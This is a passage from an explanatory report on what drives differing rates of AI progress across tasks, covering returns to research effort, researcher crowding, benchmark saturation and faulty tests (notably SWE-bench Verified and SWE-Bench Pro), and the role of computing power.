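growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of I

The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1, a task whose research community grows by 20% a year will eventually improve by 20% a year, whether the community began with 100 researchers or 10,000. In the long run, a small community growing by 20% a year therefore produces faster improvement than a large one growing by 5%. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes r as the number of times performance doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

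In this model, adding researchers to a task speeds up progress for a while, but progress stays fast only if the number of researchers keeps growing. A study that compared the number of researchers on each task with the current pace of progress might therefore find little correlation, even if research caused all the progress.

### Falling productivity on 93 benchmarks

In a 2020 dissertation, Tamay Besiroglu examined 93 AI benchmarks and found that research productivity, the improvement per unit of research effort, fell by between 4% and 26%. It isn't clear whether these are yearly rates or totals for the years studied, and the difference is large. If they are yearly rates, productivity would halve in 17 years at 4% and in a little over two years at 26%.

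Researchers become more productive as earlier discoveries give them more to build on, but they also duplicate more work as their numbers grow. Besiroglu found that this duplication lowered productivity more than earlier discoveries raised it.

Score ceilings could have produced the same result, but when Besiroglu allowed for them, most of the fall remained.

This evidence supports a weak version of the research-intensity explanation, in which extra researchers can speed up progress on a task but each one adds less than the last. Large differences in the number of researchers would produce much smaller differences in the rate of improvement. If λ were 0.5, a task with a hundred times as many researchers would initially improve only ten times as fast.

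Since 2020, when Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported falling research productivity in many industries, economists have argued about whether ideas are getting harder to find. The answer depends on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. The OECD illustrates the dispute with US corn. From 1980 to 2008, the amount of agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Some critics say this shows ideas were no harder to find, because the same effort kept producing the same gain. But percentage growth slowed, because 1.5 bushels is a smaller share of a larger yield.

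In Jones's equation, the corn example corresponds to a β of 1. If β is between 0 and 1, a fixed group of researchers makes larger absolute gains every year, but percentage growth still slows. So a claim that research on an AI task has become less productive needs to be checked to see if it still holds under a different measure, just like a claim that one task improved faster than another.

### Estimating the returns

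Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program that anyone may contribute to. Its developers publish estimates of how much each version improved. Erdil and colleagues converted its Elo ratings into efficiency, counting every 99 points as a doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers try out changes to the program. This gave them 255 data points between 2013 and 2024.

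Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, which makes r about 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. With that value of λ, ten times as many tests would make Stockfish improve about 2.5 times as fast at first. If testing made no difference, a result this strong would turn up only about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). But when they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, it did only slightly better than a version in which research had no effect.

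In the chess data, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year. A popular shortcut for estimating r divides the first rate by the second, which gives 2.4, almost three times the fuller estimate. The shortcut is reliable when both quantities grow at steady rates, but the volume of testing on Stockfish rose and fell.

However, the chess result is stronger evidence that more experiments speed up progress than that more researchers do. Each test on Fishtest plays a modified program against the existing one over many games, so the number of tests depends on the computers available as well as on how many ideas the developers have.

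For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues counted the authors who published on each subject. Two of these, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), are branches of AI. The other two are SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

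| | Time for efficiency to double | Implied yearly growth in authors | Estimated r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

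The growth rates for the number of authors were calculated backwards from the shortcut estimates of r that Erdil and colleagues also give. They fit the model's long-run prediction fairly well, since efficiency rose fastest in the two subjects where the number of authors grew fastest. But SAT solvers improved about three times as fast as linear programming, even though the number of authors grew at almost the same rate in both.

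That gap may not be real, because the doubling time for SAT solvers is a rough inference. It is based on the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and another study's statement that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. The figure for reinforcement learning also measures efficiency by how much experience a system needs to learn, while the others measure it by computation.

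The intervals are wide because Erdil and colleagues started with a range of plausible values from 0.03 to 37.5 and had only one overall growth figure per subject to narrow it. Any r between about 1.3 and 2.4 lies inside all four intervals. The estimates therefore don't show that returns to research are higher for some of these tasks than for others, even though the central estimates range from 1.08 to 3.54.

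Erdil and colleagues also warn against relying on a measure of research input unless it predicts progress better than the assumption that research has no effect. They write that in practice, often no available measure does. Their example is US productivity from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974, so the 67 years of data held about as much information for separating λ from β as three unrelated observations would. The test for an effect of research gave a p-value of 0.13, which is too high to rule out chance.

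This shows that two smoothly rising lines are weak evidence about whether one causes the other. Few people would conclude from it that research doesn't matter to the economy. The same problem applies to many AI tasks, because their long-run records contain little besides smoothly rising lines.

### A larger role for researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give researchers a much larger weight than computers:

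output = productivity × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

With these exponents, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 1.74, while doubling compute multiplies it by 1.15. Douglas and Verstyuk compared the formula with papers, patents and several measures of AI performance. One of these performance measures was a new index that combines record scores from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets and also rises when researchers introduce new pairs. The formula accounted for 73% of the variation in that index over 14 observations.

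The exponents come from data on US research and development firms, not from AI results. Employees' pay makes up about 80% of the value these firms add. Economic theory implies that in competitive markets an input's share of income equals its exponent in a formula of this kind, so Douglas and Verstyuk gave researchers an exponent of 0.8 and compute the remaining 0.2. Using outside data prevented them from adjusting the exponents until the curve fitted. But 0.8 measures how research firms divide their income, and it equals the effect of extra researchers on AI only if the theory holds for the AI industry.

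The formula's good fit is only weak evidence for it, because many combinations of rising inputs would match a rising index. The formula also can't explain why AI improves faster at some tasks than others. Its research input is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts employed in the United States, and its compute input is also a national total, so both are the same for chess as for image classification.

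The exponent on researchers can be large even if they didn't produce most of the growth. Compute increased so much faster than the workforce that Douglas and Verstyuk still call compute the dominant driver of progress.

### When attention follows success

Researchers may be drawn to tasks that are already improving. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in around 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. A new record became "a watershed for many community members". They also found that groups were more likely to set records if they persevered and spanned several institutions, which a simple count of researchers doesn't measure.

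Researchers have career reasons to switch to methods that are succeeding. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, traced the 20-year careers of more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists around 2012, when a deep learning system called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. They argue that persistence, usually a virtue in science, can become a liability when a field abruptly changes direction. If scientists respond by switching to deep learning, the tasks where it works best will gain researchers because AI is already improving at them.

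Researchers also concentrate on particular datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues measured this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers on a task use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would reach that figure if researchers used one dataset 68 times and each of the others 8 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though by less in language tasks.

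Just twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of the dataset uses in the study. Koch and colleagues suggest a "Matthew effect", in which success attracts attention, which brings more success. A researcher gains credibility by doing well on a well-known dataset, even if a lesser-known one would suit the problem better.

This concentration could speed up progress or slow it down. A shared dataset makes results easy to compare and lets researchers build on whichever method did best. But hundreds of groups working on the same few datasets are likely to try many of the same ideas, which is the crowding that Besiroglu found. Koch and colleagues didn't measure how concentration affects scores.

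Researchers also move away from tasks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) counted how often papers from 2020 to 2025 used well-known datasets. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, and attention shifted towards language models and complex reasoning.

Reverse causation can bias the estimates in either direction. A simple comparison will exaggerate what researchers contribute if they crowd into tasks that are improving anyway, and understate it if they crowd into stuck tasks because the remaining problems seem important or interesting. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could overturn even their chess result.

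The usual remedy is to find something that changes the number of researchers on a task without affecting its progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but couldn't find a convincing candidate with enough data.

Launching a benchmark or prize can quickly draw researchers to a task, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether this makes AI improve faster at the task. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that benchmarking set the stage for the deep learning revolution, but the Max Planck Institute's page describes the success of benchmarks as "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

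A study of whether contests speed up progress would have to account for how organisers choose tasks. People tend to launch a contest when a task looks important and nearly within reach, so AI might have improved quickly at it anyway. A new benchmark also reveals progress that nobody was measuring before. A funder with twenty good contest proposals could avoid both problems by funding ten at random and tracking all twenty tasks on existing tests. The difference in improvement between the two groups would show the contests' effect.

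### Whose work to count

All these estimates need a count of the research that goes into a task, but much of that research happens outside work on the task itself. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the price of artificial light, which better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all lowered. They left lighting out because they "did not know how to construct a research series" that covered everything relevant.

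AI tasks share even more research. When Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020, its efficiency jumped. The technique came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so a count of tests on Stockfish leaves out the work of inventing it. Research on a small task can also help with a large one. METR notes that Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, was invented for the NanoGPT speedrun and has since been widely adopted.

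Researchers often use datasets that were built for other tasks. Koch and colleagues found that in the median research community they studied, 57.8% of papers used datasets borrowed from another task. The median was 71.9% for computer vision communities and 27.4% for language communities. Only 7.5% of image generation papers tested their systems on datasets built for image generation. This borrowing suggests that the boundaries between tasks are a poor guide to which researchers contribute to which tasks, although papers that borrow a dataset don't necessarily borrow a method.

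Some tasks improve faster than others that have more researchers, and spillovers from research on other tasks could explain some of these cases. Forethought cites estimates by OpenAI that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every 16 months, while for Go it halved every 4 months, even though far more people worked on images. But the leading Go programs used convolutional networks, a design that researchers had refined on images. The Go estimate is also rougher and covers a shorter period, so a few early gains can account for most of the measured improvement.

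The estimate of r depends on how broadly one counts researchers, so counting more broadly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that efficiency on a task grows by 60% a year. If the number of specialists on that task also grows by 60% a year, the shortcut gives an r of 1. If the wider field that supplies many of their ideas grows by only 20% a year, it gives an r of 3. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow counts often grow much faster in young fields because they start from a small base. Two tasks could therefore appear to have very different returns only because someone counted researchers more narrowly for one of them.

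Counts of published authors can also miss people who helped set a record, because leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret. Broad counts can include many people who had no effect on it. According to Forethought, most of the world's AI software researchers, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, don't work on improving the most capable systems.

A few estimates are for individual companies. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, an r of about 0.95. Their estimate treats research input as a mixture of staff and the compute used for experiments, with staff receiving about two-thirds of the weight. In the long run, raising the growth rate of staff by 10 percentage points would raise the growth rate of efficiency by about 6 points, since 0.95 × 0.67 is 0.64.

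AI systems now do some of the research, which makes headcounts even less informative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that since the launch of coding agents, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has made AI research about 9% more productive. A ten-point rise would let the same staff do the work of a staff 2.4 times as large. Cunningham and colleagues describe the estimate as back-of-the-envelope, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them.

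AI working alone achieved less on the NanoGPT speedrun. When METR gave several models more than $10,000 to spend on improving the record, the older models made no improvements that held up when rechecked. The best models were more cost-effective than people up to a budget of about $3,000, but beyond that, people would have made more progress for the same money.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Those figures would give a much better measure of total research input. They still wouldn't show how much effort went into each task, because the same staff often improve a single model that attempts nearly every task.

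## When scores stop rising, has progress stopped or has the benchmark run out?

Scores can level off while AI systems keep improving at the same rate. Suppose AI's ability at a task rises by one unit every year, and scores follow the S-shaped curve from Epoch AI's equation with a slope of 1. The table gives the scores on two versions of a benchmark. In the second, every system fails 16% of the problems because those problems are faulty.

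| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score, all problems sound | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Score, 16% of problems faulty | 10% | 23% | 42% | 61% | 74% | 80% | 82% |

On the sound version, the score rises by 23 points between years 2 and 3 but by only 3 points between years 5 and 6, although ability rises by the same amount in both periods. The faulty version is more misleading because its scores of 74%, 80% and 82% make progress seem to be stalling with about a fifth of the problems unsolved, when the systems have solved nearly every problem that can be solved.

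Converting scores to log-odds corrects the first distortion, so the sound version shows a gain of exactly 1 every year. It doesn't correct the second, because the conversion works only if the real ceiling is known. On the faulty version, the gain in log-odds falls from 0.79 between years 2 and 3 to 0.16 between years 5 and 6.

The scores also become less precise near the top. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that systems master the easy problems first, and that a problem every strong system solves no longer helps distinguish between them. If all the leading systems solve the same 450 problems on a 500-problem benchmark, their scores can differ only on the other 50.

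### How low the real ceiling can be

Benchmarks with thousands of problems nearly always contain some bad ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. A system that answered every question correctly might therefore score only 95%. When scores are near the maximum, errors of this size can change how systems rank. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before other researchers revised the questions, and second from the top afterwards.

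The program that marks the answers can lower the ceiling much further. Truong and colleagues checked how one popular testing program marks the first 100 GSM8K questions and found faults in about 30. Only one of these questions was ambiguous, and one had a wrong official answer. In the other 28 or so, the program rejected correct answers because of their format, such as "$7.00" when it expected "$7". A benchmark's ceiling therefore depends on the marking as well as on the questions.

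### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, has the best-documented ceiling. Each of its 500 problems comes from an open-source Python project. A system reads a report of a bug or missing feature and changes the code without seeing the tests used to grade the change. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own solution.

OpenAI had already tried to remove the bad problems when it built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version. But progress later slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

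To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required one particular solution. In one problem, the tests require a function called get_annotation, but the problem never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for work that the problem didn't ask for. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others.

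If no system could pass those 82 problems, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. The slowdown then looks very different:

| Change over the six months | Assuming a ceiling of 100% | Assuming a ceiling of 83.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems left unsolved | from about 125 to 95 | from about 43 to 13 |
| Factor by which they fell | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.35 | 1.25 |

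With the lower ceiling, the same two scores represent about three and a half times as much progress.

However, a model can score above the 83.6% ceiling by reproducing original solutions it has memorized, which can pass tests that reject every other correct solution. Developers train their models on public code, which includes these projects. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, each could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the task for some problems. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. If all 31 problems were among the 82 faulty ones, GPT-5.2's ceiling would have been about 90%.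 Some of the last few points of progress may therefore come from better memory instead of better programming.

Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. This disagreement matters more as scores rise. When the best system solved 30% of the problems, it made little difference whether 5% or 16% were faulty. At 80.9%, a 5% error rate leaves about 14 points of room for improvement, while a 16% error rate leaves about 3.

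Lenient tests caused the opposite error. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used stricter tests to recheck 11,041 code changes from the 30 top-ranked systems that had passed the original tests, and about one in five failed. In one problem, a program has to convert a database password to text before using it, but the original tests only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong solutions passed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Language models wrote the stricter tests, which may have rejected some correct solutions, although Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests tied to one way of solving the problem.

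Software maintainers also apply stricter standards than the original tests do. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and found that they would not have accepted many of the changes.

Overly strict tests understate a system's ability, and overly lenient tests overstate it. Roughly combining the two audits suggests that the top system in the study by Yu and colleagues solved about 74% of the sound problems (62.2% out of a possible 83.6%). On that estimate, the benchmark was nearly saturated while the task was still some way from solved.

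### The replacement had faults too

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and harder problems. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reports that the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the problems were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken problems, and a team of engineers found 249.

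One system scored 80.3%, above the limit of about 70% that would apply if every broken problem were impossible to pass. A system could exceed that limit because some broken problems had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passed, and because a system can sometimes guess or remember what an unreasonable test requires. The share of faulty problems is therefore a poor guide to the highest achievable score unless the audit also shows whether each fault raises or lowers scores.

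Yu and colleagues also applied their method to 150 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, which are much harder for AI than those in the older benchmark. They could tighten the tests about as often, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests.

Scale, which runs SWE-Bench Pro's official leaderboards, released a checked version of the benchmark with 642 problems in September 2026. A month later, Morph, which sells coding tools, listed three figures that could each be mistaken for the best score: 51.5%, 61.5% and 89.9%. They came from different sets of problems and used different supporting software, so they aren't directly comparable.

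### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. They read 61 reports that major AI developers published between 2022 and 2025 and selected text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them and had reasonably current leaderboards. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, for a total of 60 benchmarks.

They call a benchmark saturated if its scores can't reliably separate the best models and those models are also close to the ceiling. If the models are inseparable but far from the ceiling, they call it stagnated. Their index, S, is calculated from the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

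SE = √[(s₁ × (1 − s₁) + s₅ × (1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly the difference luck would produce between two equally good models. R is the actual gap divided by SE. S is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

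The unusual part is m, the effective number of problems. Standard statistics would use the actual number, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to stop the largest from dominating the results. The choice has a large effect. Here is the index for a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90%:

| | 10,000 problems | 400 problems |
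|---|---|---|
| Effective number, m | 100 | 20 |
| Standard error of the gap | 4.0 points | 9.0 points |
| R | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| S | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| S with the actual number of problems | below 0.001 | 0.38 |

Both benchmarks count as highly saturated. But on the one with 10,000 problems, the two-point gap between the first and fifth models is almost five standard errors, so the first is almost certainly better, even though the index rates that benchmark as nearly useless for comparing them.

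Akhtar and colleagues sorted their 60 benchmarks into five saturation bands. They found that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top band. When they replaced the square root with the actual number of problems, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore fairly good evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but weak evidence that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

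S also doesn't measure how close the models are to the ceiling, even though the definition requires it. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the top model always counts as having reached it. In their own examples, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and S is 0.92. On LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly add new questions, S is higher, at 0.99, but the scores are only about 79%. They acknowledge that LiveBench looks stagnant rather than solved. Five models that all scored between 10% and 11% on 400 problems would also have an S of 0.99.

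The count of 29 is therefore the number of benchmarks on which the leading models score close together, for whatever reason, and can't be read as the number that have run out of room. Stanford University's AIMS Lab, which publishes question-by-question results, lists SWE-bench Verified as unsaturated in its *SWE-bench Verified* entry, although OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on it. Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends on whether the test is that scores still differ or that the differences are still meaningful.

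### Age, popularity and secrecy

Older benchmarks are somewhat more likely to be saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past 24 months and 54.5% of those older than 60 months. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included many benchmark properties. The regression covered only 60 benchmarks.

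A snapshot of this kind can't show how fast benchmarks saturate. If 43% of unsaturated benchmarks became saturated every two years, about three-quarters would be saturated after five years, well above the 54.5% in the sample. Newer benchmarks may be saturating faster than older ones did, or companies may have stopped reporting many old benchmarks once they were saturated, which would have kept them out of the sample. Researchers would need to follow each benchmark from its release to distinguish between these explanations.

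The other consistent predictor was the number of problems, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Part of this relationship is real, since more problems allow finer comparisons. But the number of problems is also part of the formula for S, so the two would be correlated even if size had no effect on how models perform. In the worked example, going from 400 problems to 10,000 lowered S from 0.95 to 0.78 with the same scores.

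Akhtar and colleagues' results provide little evidence that benchmarks saturate faster when they get more attention from researchers. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but after controlling for age, the correlation was only 0.22 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.12). Saturation was even more weakly correlated with the growth rate of citations (0.13) and the number of company reports that mention a benchmark (0.05).

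This doesn't rule out an effect of attention. With so few benchmarks, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.45. Citations are also an imperfect measure of effort, because people cite a benchmark for many reasons besides trying to beat its record. Controlling for age may remove part of the effect, since people have had more time to work on older benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of cumulative exposure cause saturation, but their data can't confirm it.

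The four benchmarks that kept their test questions secret were about as saturated as the 56 public ones. Many developers hope that secrecy will stop models from learning the answers in training, but four benchmarks are too few to show whether it helps, unless the benefit is very large. The 31 benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were also about as saturated as the 28 multiple-choice ones, which is a more balanced comparison.

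Some apparent differences in saturation were mostly due to age. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but also 16 months older on average. The 40 of 60 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the rest and about 20 months older. Faults could cause saturation by lowering the highest achievable score, or people may have had more time to find faults in older benchmarks. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues caution that age still complicates the comparison.

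### Telling saturation from stagnation

One way to find out why scores have bunched together is to give the same systems a harder benchmark for the same task. If systems that tied on the old benchmark score differently on the new one, the old one could no longer separate them. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives an example. Two versions of GPT-4 were one point apart on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and nine points apart on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

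SWE-Bench Pro provided similar evidence about software. Its record score rose by 57 points in eight months, or 0.32 a month in log-odds. The rate on SWE-bench Verified was 0.06 a month assuming a ceiling of 100%, and 0.21 assuming a ceiling of 83.6%. The two benchmarks have different tasks and different flaws, so the rates needn't match exactly. But systems were evidently still improving at software repair, since they gained this quickly on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark.

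A successor benchmark is useful only if it tests the same skill without repeating the original's errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro had reappeared in later benchmarks because their makers assumed the original answers were right. Sometimes an error reappeared across many variants of one question.

Another approach is to compare AI with people, because if people do much better than the best systems, the benchmark must still have room. Stanford HAI reports that people read about 90% of the clock faces in ClockBench correctly, while the best model in March 2026 managed about half. If scores had stopped rising there, a ceiling couldn't have been the reason. The comparison is less useful once AI has caught up, because human performance can be well below the ceiling. Expert reviewers score 81.2% on GPQA's hardest science questions,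 and by the end of 2025 the best model scored 93%.

Measuring scores against a human baseline can also make a benchmark look closer to saturation than it is. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose to "close to 100%" of the human baseline in 2025. The best actual score in the report's ranking of models that all used the same supporting software is 76.8%.

The most direct approach is to examine the remaining errors, as OpenAI did. Truong and colleagues reduced the work by looking for questions that better models fail more often than worse ones, a sign that the official answer may be wrong. They ranked the questions on each of nine benchmarks by how strongly they showed this pattern, and experts checked the 50 most suspicious on each. On the benchmark with the most faults, 84% of the checked questions were flawed.

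Such results are easy to misread as error rates. Stanford HAI, citing this study, states that 42% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. But 42 appears to be the number of flawed questions among the 50 most suspicious, since 42 out of 50 is 84%. It provides very little information about the rest of the benchmark's roughly 1,000 questions.

Audits should also include problems that systems appear to have solved. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it was bound to find mainly faults that lowered scores. Yu and colleagues found thousands of wrong solutions among the apparent successes. Auditing only the failures would suggest that a benchmark is exhausted, even when auditing only the successes would suggest that plenty of room is left.

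### How quickly new benchmarks fill up

Stanford HAI concludes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. Its own figures show very fast progress, though not always saturation:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | under 10% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) |
| OSWorld | Carrying out tasks on a computer | about 12% | 66.3% (2025) |
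| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 38.8% (2023) | 93% (2025) |

Akhtar and colleagues give the first GPQA score as GPT-4's result when the benchmark appeared. In about two years, models went from getting most GPQA questions wrong to getting most of them right. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose some 30 points in one year but were still well below any likely ceiling by the end. Its S in Akhtar and colleagues' study was only 0.22, because the top five models were 11.4 points apart.

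When benchmarks saturate this quickly, the apparent pace of progress on a task depends on how soon someone builds a harder benchmark. Scores flatten as models reach the top of the old one, and progress becomes visible again when the replacement appears. Tasks that interest many researchers will probably get a replacement sooner. A neglected task may keep its old benchmark and appear to stop improving, even if the same general-purpose models keep getting better at it. Some of the apparent effect of research intensity on progress may therefore come from how soon benchmarks are replaced.

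### Measured pace and real pace

Saturation can explain large differences in the measured pace of progress. In the first example, the same yearly improvement raised the score by 23 points in the middle of the range and by 3 near the top. Saturation could also have caused many of the early plateaus in Ott and colleagues' survey. But research productivity still fell in Besiroglu's study after he allowed for ceilings, so they don't explain everything. They also can't explain slow progress where scores are low. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

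A saturated benchmark can change the real pace of progress only by changing how developers work. Developers who can no longer see whether a new method helps may make slower progress on the task, or they may move to one where success is easier to demonstrate, which would slow progress on the first task and speed it up on the second. OpenAI says that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, and it changed which coding benchmark it reported when SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative. But this shows only that the company changed how it measured progress, since it may have kept training its models for software repair as before.

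Researchers could test for a real slowdown by building a new, harder benchmark for a task whose old benchmark is saturated, then running it on models released before and after the old one saturated. The results would show whether improvement had slowed once the old scores stopped being useful. Unlike the original records, these scores would all come from the same problems, graded the same way.

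## How much does computing power explain?

Compute could account for most of the improvement on every task without explaining why some tasks improve faster than others. Suppose developers use ten times as much compute every five years on both task J and task K, and each tenfold increase halves the errors on either task. Compute then explains all the improvement, but the two tasks improve at the same speed. Compute can explain a difference in speed only if developers increase it faster on one task, or if the same increase produces a larger gain on one of them.

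### Five fields over several decades

More compute lets a chess program look further ahead. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has 10,000 positions to evaluate, and one that looks six moves ahead has a million. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each box affects its neighbours. Halving the length of each box's sides takes eight times as much compute.

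Because each step costs a multiple of the one before, steady improvement should require exponential growth in compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found this pattern in the records of five fields:

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain with ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for | Data points | Yearly growth in compute |
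|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 | 38% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 | 95% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 | 51% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure (0–100) | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 | 145% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate of exploratory wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 | 70% |

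The fourth column shows how closely performance follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The figure would be 100% if every system lay exactly on the line. For weather, it falls from 94% for forecasts three days ahead to 73% for those seven days ahead.

The last two rows are the least reliable. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable compute figures for only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped all except BP because the data were too few or looked wrong. The BP estimates are also hard to believe. Under these estimates, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year with constant compute, as the easy wells ran out. BP took a little over four years to increase its compute tenfold. In that time, the added compute would have raised the success rate by 43 points, and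 the shortage of easy wells would have lowered it by about 60. At that rate, BP's success rate would have fallen by more than 80 points in two decades.

### What the chess record can show

The ratings of chess programs rose by an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, while their compute grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 powers of ten. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that growth would add 34 points a year, so compute appears to account for nine-tenths of the improvement. By the same calculation, growth in compute accounts for about 2.7 °F of the 2.8 °F fall in the average error of three-day weather forecasts between 1972 and 2017.

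However, the chess calculation would have given almost the same answer if compute had no effect. Programmers also found better methods during those decades, and both ratings and compute rose fairly steadily. The year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of chess programs' compute. If ratings had risen by 37.6 points a year purely because of better methods, the calculation would still have attributed about 88% of the rise to compute. That is 33 points a year, compared with the actual result of 34.

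The range of 49% to 94% therefore includes the effect of any better methods that arrived at the same time, so it doesn't measure the contribution of compute alone.

Thompson and colleagues instead use experiments to argue that compute causes improvement. Before the US weather agency NOAA buys a faster machine, for example, it can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. The owners of these systems have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, which would make little sense if it didn't help.

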